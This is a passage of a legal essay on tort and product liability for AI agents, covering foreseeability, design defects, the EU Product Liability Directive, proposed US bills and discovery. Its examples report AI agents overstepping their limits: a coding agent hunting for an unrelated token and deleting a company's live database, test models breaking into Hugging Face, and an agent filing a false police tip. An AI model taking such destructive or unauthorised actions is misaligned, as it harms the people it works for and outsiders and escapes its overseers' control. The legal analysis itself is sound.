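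Under proximate cause, the jury looks at what actually happened. A plaintiff can lose because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the chain of events was too strange, or because the victim was outside the group of people at risk. Still, courts have held harm to be foreseeable after some very strange chains of events, and Abungu cites two examples. In one, a collision sent a railway engine speeding around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

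### General and specific descriptions

A lawyer could describe the PocketOS accident at several levels of detail. The most specific description would list every step from the mismatched credential to the loss of the backups. Nobody could have predicted that sequence, but the same is true of most car crashes. The most general description is that an AI agent caused a loss, which anyone could have predicted but which doesn't help a company decide what to do. A description between these two is that a coding agent with access to powerful credentials may delete live data. A reasonable software company would have expected that in April 2026, and PocketOS had already written a rule against destructive commands.

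The middle description is the best one for a court to use because it matches the precaution. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whichever route the agent took, so a company deciding whether to restrict its tokens did not need to predict the route. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, similarly limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.

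Some scholars would define the foreseeable harm fairly generally. Herbosch argues that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. He applies this test to a deployer's decision to rely on the agent, or to keep relying on it, since a deployer knows that any AI system sometimes errs and can usually tell what an error would damage. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned about the gap in criminal law, makes a similar argument about proximate cause. In Abungu's account, Weil wants courts to hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil accepts that this will be contentious for misuse by criminals and for complicated failures of alignment, where a model pursues something its makers did not intend. The retired judge MacKenzie (2025), in *AI Tort Liability*, thinks ordinary negligence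 law already handles this correctly, because an agent's behaviour can be "reasonably foreseeable, even if not perfectly predictable".

A developer may be unable to predict which command its agent will run next and still know that some commands delete data. According to Abungu, Yavar Bathaee and many others take the opposing view that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, the law can hardly expect a reasonable person to. This is a good argument that the specific chain of steps was unforeseeable, but a poor argument that the category of harm was.

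Herbosch's reasoning is weaker where it relies on current AI systems doing narrow jobs. He thought this would keep the category of harm predictable, since a driving system causes collisions and a diagnostic tool causes wrong diagnoses. He conceded that this might change as agents became more autonomous, but an agent with a command line, a browser and an email account can already cause most kinds of harm that a person at a computer can. A lawyer could describe the false murder tip in Philadelphia as an unwanted submission to a real website, which sounds foreseeable, or as a false report to the police, which sounds much less so.

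British courts have faced the same difficulty in cases that didn't involve AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole, the vapour exploded, and an eight-year-old boy suffered severe burns. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. But in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The man lost because the Court of Appeal held that an eruption was a different kind of accident from the splash his employer could have foreseen. The two decisions are hard to reconcile except by how broadly the judges described the danger. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's test for autonomous AI depends on whether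 "acts of the kind" were unforeseeable, so English judges still have to choose how broadly to describe what the AI did.

### Abungu's argument for a broader duty

Abungu wants American judges to use a general description when they decide duty, and bases this on developers' design choices. Engineers design a component by specifying its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and they leave out everything else. Abungu takes this idea from Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, who give the example of a coffee machine whose designer assumes water and beans without asking where they come from. Abungu calls such decisions abstraction choices. A developer that uses a very large neural network when a decision tree or written rules would have been possible gains accuracy but gives up the ability to explain the results. A developer that trains an agent by rewarding success, and lets it find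 its own strategies, gives up the ability to specify what it will do in each situation. On this view, a developer should not be able to defeat a claim by pointing to opacity or unpredictability that resulted from its own design.

Abungu answers three objections. The first is that systems this complex are inherently unpredictable. He replies that developers chose the complexity and could have done more to limit its effects. The second is that AI companies spend money on making models interpretable, which he regards as a belated repair by companies that still put performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. He argues that this does not make the practice reasonable because, as Judge Hand reasoned in the case of the tugs without radios, a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care.

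The first reply is only partly convincing, because it depends on whether a more predictable system could have done the job. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Hospitals can schedule operations with ordinary rule-based software, so using an agent there is a real choice. But a decision tree cannot write software, so the alternative to building a coding agent was not to build one. Even then, the argument shows that the developer knowingly accepted surprises. That is a good reason to make the developer owe care, but it does not show that any particular surprise was foreseeable.

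American courts have some precedent for holding a defendant's choices against it in this way. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths. A court would face a similar problem if an agent kept no logs.

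The proposal has three parts:

- Courts should leave the law alone where it already favours plaintiffs. In states such as Oregon, judges in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide duty.
- Courts elsewhere should make duty easier to establish. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let policy reasons displace it, only extraordinary reasons such as national security should suffice. In states such as New York, which examine the particular facts, judges should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.
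- Juries should go on examining the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause.

In the hospital case, a New York judge might currently accept the developer's argument that nobody could have anticipated how the agent's planning would interact with the hospital's data, and dismiss the claim. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether a malfunction or misalignment had injured someone. The family would then have to persuade a jury that the developer had been careless.

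Abungu concentrates on duty because he thinks it is the worst obstacle for plaintiffs. Duty is also a question of law, so a judge can settle it with a general rule, whereas a general rule about breach or proximate cause would interfere with the jury's job. Kentucky moved to a more general approach partly because its judges had been dismissing too many claims. The proposal would probably change fewer results than Abungu suggests, since American courts already find a duty readily when the harm is physical. It would matter most in states whose judges ask for detailed proof of foreseeability at the start.

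One objection is that a category containing every injury from every malfunction excludes nothing, so foreseeability would no longer limit duty. Abungu considered narrowing the category to injuries that the plaintiff could trace to a specific design choice, but decided against it because the choices that make agents unpredictable also make them useful. He replies that the duty covers only personal injury, and that a developer can still win by showing that it took reasonable care or that the particular harm was unforeseeable. This is a fair answer as long as juries apply a real limit later. But if courts also adopted Weil's broad reading of proximate cause, foreseeability would exclude very little at either stage, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the plaintiff could name a precaution worth taking.

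The limit to personal injury also excludes most of the agent incidents so far. PocketOS lost data, and Hugging Face lost staff time and some secrets. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to economic and emotional harm when a model does something that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into another company's systems would probably qualify. He would also let a plaintiff in such a case reach the jury without further evidence of breach. The developer would then find it much harder to end the case early by arguing that nobody could have predicted the behaviour.

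### What a test result tells the company

What a company should have foreseen depends on what it knew or could have found out, so test results can make later harm foreseeable. If a red team finds that an agent sometimes uses credentials nobody gave it, the developer has notice, the legal term for knowledge or for information from which a reasonable person would have known. If the agent later does the same thing to a customer by a different route, the developer can hardly call it unforeseeable.

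If the developer publishes the finding, it also gives notice to every deployer who could reasonably have read it. A jury would expect a bank's security team to read a model's test results before letting the model send payments, and might expect less of a firm the size of PocketOS. If the developer keeps the finding to itself, the plaintiff can also fault it for not disclosing the problem, because Herbosch and the lawyers in Singapore's IMDA group both expect developers to tell deployers about known weaknesses. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, would expect least of consumers, who tend to assume that a machine will behave as a person would. Rane's example is a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury put more of the fault on the driver but still held Tesla liable.

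A published failure rate can make harm foreseeable even if failure on any one task is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent deletes something it shouldn't in one task out of 10,000. A company that gives it 50 tasks a day for 250 days runs 12,500 tasks a year. If each task carries the same independent risk, the company should expect an average of 1.25 deletions a year and has about a 71% chance of at least one. It couldn't say a deletion came as a surprise, though it would still have to decide whether the likely damage justified a precaution.

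Published warnings and other people's accidents also put a company on notice. Abungu cites researchers who warned in 2024 that agents might override or misinterpret their safeguards. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion reached a wide audience in April 2026, and the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures followed in July. A company that suffered the same deletion in December 2026 would therefore have more trouble calling it unforeseeable than PocketOS would have had in April.

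A developer whose tests found no failures will want to use that as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tests it ran and under what conditions. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which for the company above would mean 125 failures a year. Testers who put a coding agent in a clean environment with no stray tokens could run it a million times and never see what happened at PocketOS. MacKenzie also expects developers to test for known failure modes, so clean results would do little to help a developer that skipped a failure mode others had already reported.

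Rane goes further, proposing that courts presume AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut the presumptions against it with evidence such as independent tests of the model on a representative sample of its actual uses, and data and code that outsiders could check. This standard is demanding for a general-purpose agent, because nobody has a full list of its uses, but it indicates when test results that reveal no problems would be persuasive. If outside testers had run an agent tens of thousands of times with realistic credentials, and it then caused a kind of harm that no one had reported, a jury could reasonably find that harm unforeseeable. Rane also describes a paradox in which the companies best able to discover dangerous behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it.

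### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has barred one version of the unforeseeability argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant may not assert as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers both developers and deployers.

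The legislature acted early, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence (*AB 316*, 2025). The committee cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

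TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded in *AB 316* (2025). The final text preserves:

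- any other affirmative defence, meaning one that the defendant has to raise and prove, such as that the plaintiff sued too late or knowingly accepted the risk;
- evidence relevant to causation;
- evidence relevant to foreseeability;
- evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

In a California suit over the PocketOS deletion, Cursor could not escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own, though the plaintiff would still have to prove every element of the claim. Cursor could ask the jury to assign most of the blame to PocketOS for its powerful token and to Railway for its missing confirmation step. It probably could not ask the jury to assign a percentage of the blame to the agent, because that would amount to the same barred defence.

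The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and the foreseeability exception narrows it further. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself but may argue that no reasonable company could have expected what it did, and largely the same facts would support both arguments. If an engineer from Cursor testified that the agent had never before searched unrelated files for a token, the judge would have to tell the jury to use that testimony only to decide what Cursor could have foreseen.

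## When the agent is treated as a product

Product liability concerns a defect in what a company supplied, so records of careful work protect a developer less than they would in negligence. Suppose Cursor had assessed the risks of its coding agent, paid outsiders to attack it and recorded a senior engineer's sign-off. These steps would help Cursor defend a negligence claim but would help much less against a strict product liability claim, because the jury would be judging whether the agent was defective, which it could be even if Cursor had developed it carefully.

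Product liability applies to companies that make or sell products, so it usually doesn't cover a deployer that only uses an agent in its own business. If a bank's payment agent sent a customer's money to a stranger, the customer might bring a product claim against the developer but would need some other claim against the bank. American courts also mostly refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases. PocketOS would have to argue that its deleted records were property, and courts have not settled whether such records are.

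### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The decision lawyers cite most often on whether AI is a product concerned a chatbot. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in 2023, shortly after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims.

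Character Technologies argued that its app was a service (Quimbee, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*) and that software is not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She also said she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises her analysis of that question as cursory (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*).

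Courts distinguished products from the ideas in them before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different. An agent is easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is. A command that deletes a database expresses no idea worth protecting, while Character.AI's harm came through conversation. The false murder tip in Philadelphia is a harder case because the harmful act consisted of words.

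*Garcia* is still weak authority. Judge Conway ruled only on a motion to dismiss, and other courts need not follow her. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered whether the app was defective or any appeals court had considered whether it was a product.

Other families had sued by then. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists a complaint against OpenAI from August 2025 over the death of a 16-year-old, and three against Character Technologies the following month. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman had predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits, but wrote that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

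Two rulings on social media show that courts have not settled what counts as a product. In 2023, a California state judge held that several social media platforms were not products, but let the plaintiffs proceed in negligence. A month later, a federal judge in California examined much the same platforms feature by feature and allowed some of the product liability claims.

### Hosted agents and custom work

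Developers' best argument against product liability is that they sell access to a service. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product mainly as tangible property and excludes services, even commercial ones. UIC Law Library points out that its notes also record that many commentators wanted software treated as a product. In contract disputes, courts have often treated mass-market software as goods and custom software as a service, and some lawyers would apply that distinction in tort.

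On that approach, Cursor would probably count as a product, because the company offers the same tool to programmers everywhere. A consultant who spent six months building a payment agent for one bank could more plausibly claim to be providing a service. Hosting a model on the developer's own servers seems a poor reason to treat it differently from a program on a disk. Product liability rests partly on the maker's control over the design and ability to spread the cost of accidents across its customers, and a developer has more control over a hosted model than over a copy it has sold. Custom work is a more serious objection to treating an agent as a product, because the fault may lie in how one customer wanted it set up. A court could respond by asking which part failed. The bank's agent might combine a standard model, a standard set of tools and a custom rule about who can approve payments,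 and only the first two would be products.

Some agents are never supplied to anyone. OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is hard to say that OpenAI had sold or distributed them. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and open-source release among the situations that product liability covers poorly. Hugging Face would probably have to rely on negligence or a new statute.

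State legislatures may decide before courts do whether product liability applies to AI agents. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, bills in Illinois, New York and other states would apply product liability to AI systems that are unreasonably dangerous or come with inadequate warnings.

### Design defects and missing warnings

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the three kinds of product defect that American law recognises: design, manufacturing and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was. This category rarely suits software because every copy is the same. A plaintiff might argue that an agent which ignores its own safety rules has departed from its design. The developer would reply, probably correctly, that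 this is a matter of design because every copy of the model has the same tendency.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Most programmers would not expect an agent doing routine work in a staging environment to delete the live database, so PocketOS could make a decent argument under this test. The test works less well when ordinary users don't know how safe a product could be, so California courts reserve it for cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design.

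The risk-utility test asks whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the *Restatement*'s version, which many states follow, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. But California lets plaintiffs use either this test or the consumer-expectations test, and if they use risk-utility, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design.

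The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula, but the cost of the alternative includes any loss of usefulness to customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent has 100,000 users and that ten of them a year lose live data worth $200,000 each. A confirmation step before destructive commands would prevent eight of those losses, saving $1.6 million a year. It would take each user ten minutes a year, which at $60 an hour comes to $1 million. Because the savings exceed the cost, the agent is defective without the step. If the step took each user 20 minutes a year, it would cost $2 million, and the plaintiff would have to propose a less disruptive alternative, such as the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard.

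This similarity means that "strict" liability for design is often less strict than its name suggests. A plaintiff must still show that a better design was reasonable, usually judged by what people knew when the company supplied the product. But the company's process matters less than it would in a negligence case, because a design can be defective even if the developer chose it after a long and honest risk assessment.

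Deployment records can help either side:

| Test | Record that helps the plaintiff | Record that helps the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Advertising that promised more safety than the agent had | Notices that users saw before they relied on the agent |
| Risk-utility | A safeguard the company considered and rejected | Tests showing that the safeguard did not work or created other dangers |
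| Failure to warn | A known limit missing from the instructions | A prominent warning about that limit |

A safeguard that the developer considered and rejected is especially useful to a plaintiff, who would otherwise have to hire an expert to devise an alternative design and persuade the jury that it was practical. Suppose a risk assessment contains the entry "confirmation before deletions: two weeks' work, deferred, users dislike prompts". The developer has described the alternative, estimated the work involved and shown that it knew about the danger. Its reason for deferring the safeguard also matters a good deal. If it had recorded that testers approved 95% of the prompts without reading them, it could argue that the safeguard would have annoyed users without protecting them.

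A failure-to-warn claim requires a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced. Suppose a red team reports that an agent sometimes uses credentials it finds outside its task, but the developer writes in the user guide only that the agent works within the permissions it has. The plaintiff would argue that the guide should have included the red team's finding. The developer might answer that it published the finding on page 140 of a technical report, and a jury would have to decide whether that was an adequate warning for the people who used the agent. The plaintiff also has to prove that a warning would have changed what the user did. PocketOS might well have moved its token if it had known that the agent went looking for credentials, but it would have to persuade the jury of that after the harm had happened.

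Warnings protect outsiders less than they protect users. The drivers waiting for their rental cars could not have read Cursor's instructions, which would not have told them how to protect themselves anyway. Partly for this reason, courts generally do not let a manufacturer rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger through design.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest thing to a trial over an AI agent is the Autopilot case Rane uses as an example. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode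 the car's speed control.

The plaintiffs brought claims for defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Limiting it to those highways was an obvious alternative design, and Tesla knew of it because US crash investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements led drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he had not been watching the road. The company also said that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

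On 1 August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs. It put their compensation at $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Eleventh Circuit could still reduce or reverse the award on appeal.

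*Benavides* does not help decide whether a hosted agent is a product, because a car plainly is one and a jury's verdict binds nobody outside the case. But the design argument is similar, because letting Autopilot operate on an unsuitable road is much like letting a coding agent use a token for the live system. In both cases, the safer design limits where the system can act, which does not require predicting what it will do next. The verdict also suggests that a user's carelessness may not relieve a developer of all liability.

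Tesla had also told the plaintiffs that it could not find data the car had collected just before the crash, but their expert later recovered it from the car's computer. With a hosted agent, the equivalent data would probably be on the developer's servers, where a plaintiff's expert could not retrieve it without help.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product, and the recitals make clear that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, so a developer cannot avoid the directive by hosting the agent. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December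 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces continues to govern older products.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, while the software remains under its control. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so in Europe a rejected safeguard would be useful but not conclusive evidence of a defect.

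Claimants have the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must keep the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
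- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption seems especially relevant to AI. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A developer with full logs and realistic test results would be much better placed to do so, so good records keep some of their value even though liability does not depend on carelessness.

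The manufacturer also has a state-of-knowledge defence, which applies if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This is narrower than arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge was the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what companies in the industry usually knew. If researchers had published a paper showing that agents search for spare credentials, a developer that had never read it could not use the defence.

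PocketOS could not have used the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for professional purposes. A photographer could claim if her agent wiped her family pictures, but not if it wiped her clients' pictures. Businesses must rely on contracts and national law on fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

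Countries must implement the directive through national legislation, also by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved an implementing bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a victim there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they might still be unable to treat hosted software as a product. Even after every country has implemented the directive, the rules will vary, because it lets countries keep or introduce some exceptions to the state-of-knowledge defence. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded that defence under the old directive.

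The UK is not bound by the new directive and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines products as goods and electricity. It is uncertain whether that includes software with no physical form. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

### Proposals in the United States

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing American product liability law is strong enough for AI agents. Several members of Congress want a federal rule to settle whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would classify them as products. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws on a model law from the American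 Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually favours business.

A plaintiff could bring four kinds of claim against a developer under the bill. Two, for defective design and for inadequate warnings, require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The third is for breaking a specific promise the developer made about the product. Under the fourth, the developer is liable if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people using it in a foreseeable way, even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

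This mixture is awkward because a plaintiff who can prove the fourth claim, which is strict, doesn't need to prove carelessness under the first. The bill attaches its rules on defective design, including the need for a reasonable alternative, only to the first claim. Judges would have to decide whether the strict claim also requires an alternative design. If it doesn't, the rules in the first claim would hardly matter, since plaintiffs could avoid them by using the strict claim.

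The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", along with the choice of training data and the testing. A developer could not use lack of intent to argue that an agent's habit of looking for spare credentials was not part of its design. The bill also covers financial harm, so it would help PocketOS and its customers more than most existing product law does.

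Under Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from that developer. Otherwise the court would dismiss the deployer from the federal claim. State negligence law would probably still apply to a deployer that left a powerful token unsecured, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. The bill would cover any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Developers would have good reason to object, since they could no longer change the designs in question.

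The same four claims appear in a draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, according to a summary from her office. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) identifies it as the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would also impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on models' hacking skills.

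Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has gone further with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released on 7 October 2026, according to her press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc notes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI's test environment was badly built. The draft is open to comment, so its details may change before any vote.

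The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for states in July 2026. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products, even when the developer delivers them as a service. It would also rule out the defence that a model "acted unexpectedly", which California's AB 316 partly allows through its exception for foreseeability.

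The bill would make the developer's process part of the test for a defect. A court would consider whether people could realistically stop the model in time, whether the red team had enough independence and access, and whether the developer had recorded any decision to release the model despite known risks. A stop button that nobody could use in practice would count for little. Developers would have to keep these records for at least six years, and if they could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing facts were unfavorable to them. This would give a careful company more credit than a pure product test would, but it would bring back much of the inquiry into conduct that product liability is supposed to avoid.

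The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, without proof of negligence or a defect. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers would be exempt from this liability but not from other claims. None of the agent incidents of 2026 came close to these thresholds. But deaths, injuries and property damage can be added together across accidents over twelve months, so a common fault in a widely used agent might reach a threshold through many smaller accidents.

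### Whether developers should pay without fault

The main argument for strict liability is that injured people cannot find out what happened inside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. This is exaggerated for the United States, where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, but the process is slow and expensive. For example, a car rental firm that lost one Saturday's business would spend more on experts than it could recover.

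A second argument for strict liability is that nobody knows what adequate care looks like. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that developers are currently liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A young technology has few such precautions, so some victims will lose because no one yet knows how to make agents reliably obey. Strict liability would spare jurors from judging the developer's care, which they would otherwise do in hindsight. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* asks why a small business with no technical expertise, or an outsider, should bear the loss when an attacker has tricked an agent with hidden instructions. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues that strict liability would shift the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

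Critics answer that developers would pass the cost on to customers or hold back useful products. According to Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A $243 million verdict that a large laboratory could survive would probably put a start-up selling one agent out of business. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming. This objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because only negligence needs norms to measure conduct against.

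The critics' strongest point is that, under strict liability, a developer that spent $50 million on testing pays the same for a given accident as one that spent nothing. Supporters reply that the careful developer should have fewer accidents to pay for, and economists have worked out when that is enough of an incentive. The reply is less convincing for rare disasters, because a careless company may go for years without one and may be unable to pay when it comes. The public can also learn from a negligence verdict, but not from a strict liability award, that a company behaved badly.

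Courts might be able to impose strict liability without a new statute by applying the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The rule covers an activity only if it creates a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Ordinary use of coding agents meets neither condition. Training and releasing the most powerful models is more likely to qualify because only a few companies do it, but a judge would need convincing evidence that reasonable care cannot make it safe enough. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changing the law so that companies are held responsible for what their systems do.

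Even under the strictest of these rules, the plaintiff would have to prove causation. Someone whose database disappeared would have to show that an agent deleted it, which agent it was, and whose model it was running on. The logs needed to prove this would usually belong to the defendants.

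## How risk assessments, red-team reports and sign-offs become evidence

If PocketOS sued Cursor in an American federal court, it could use discovery to demand any document that was relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the case and not privileged. Cursor would have 30 days to respond and would have to say if it was withholding anything because of an objection. PocketOS's lawyers could also question witnesses under oath, normally for up to seven hours each, and might ask an engineer why they had scored a risk as "low".

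A document can be discoverable even if no jury will ever see it, and requests can go well beyond the accident itself. The drafting committee's notes on the current federal rules, in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, allow for questions about "other incidents of the same type, or involving the same product". PocketOS could therefore ask about other customers' deletions, which would help to show whether Cursor had notice of the problem. The main limit is cost, so a judge would probably not make Cursor search two years of staff messages in a dispute over one lost weekend.

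### Keeping records once a lawsuit is likely

A company must preserve relevant records as soon as it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, often well before one is filed. Once Crane had written publicly that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic could hardly say they did not foresee a lawsuit. PocketOS had the same duty because it was considering suing. For an agent's logs, the urgent step is to switch off automatic deletion, because a system that produces thousands of log entries an hour may keep them for only a few weeks.

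Spoliation means destroying or altering relevant evidence, or carelessly failing to keep it. Courts have long let jurors infer that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it (Allman, 2024), but Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) restricts that inference for electronic records. If a company loses a log because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the log can't be replaced, the judge may order only what is needed to cure any resulting harm to the other side, such as letting the plaintiff tell the jury about the gap. Judges may tell jurors to assume that the log was unfavourable, or end the case in the plaintiff's favour, only if they find that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A firm that simply forgot to stop its logs expiring should therefore escape the worst penalties in federal court, though some state courts are harsher.

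An agent might also destroy its own log. If PocketOS had kept its only log on the volume the agent deleted, the log would have been lost before anyone expected a lawsuit, so Rule 37(e) would not apply. Another party could still argue that a careful company stores its logs where the agent can't reach them.

### Testing through lawyers

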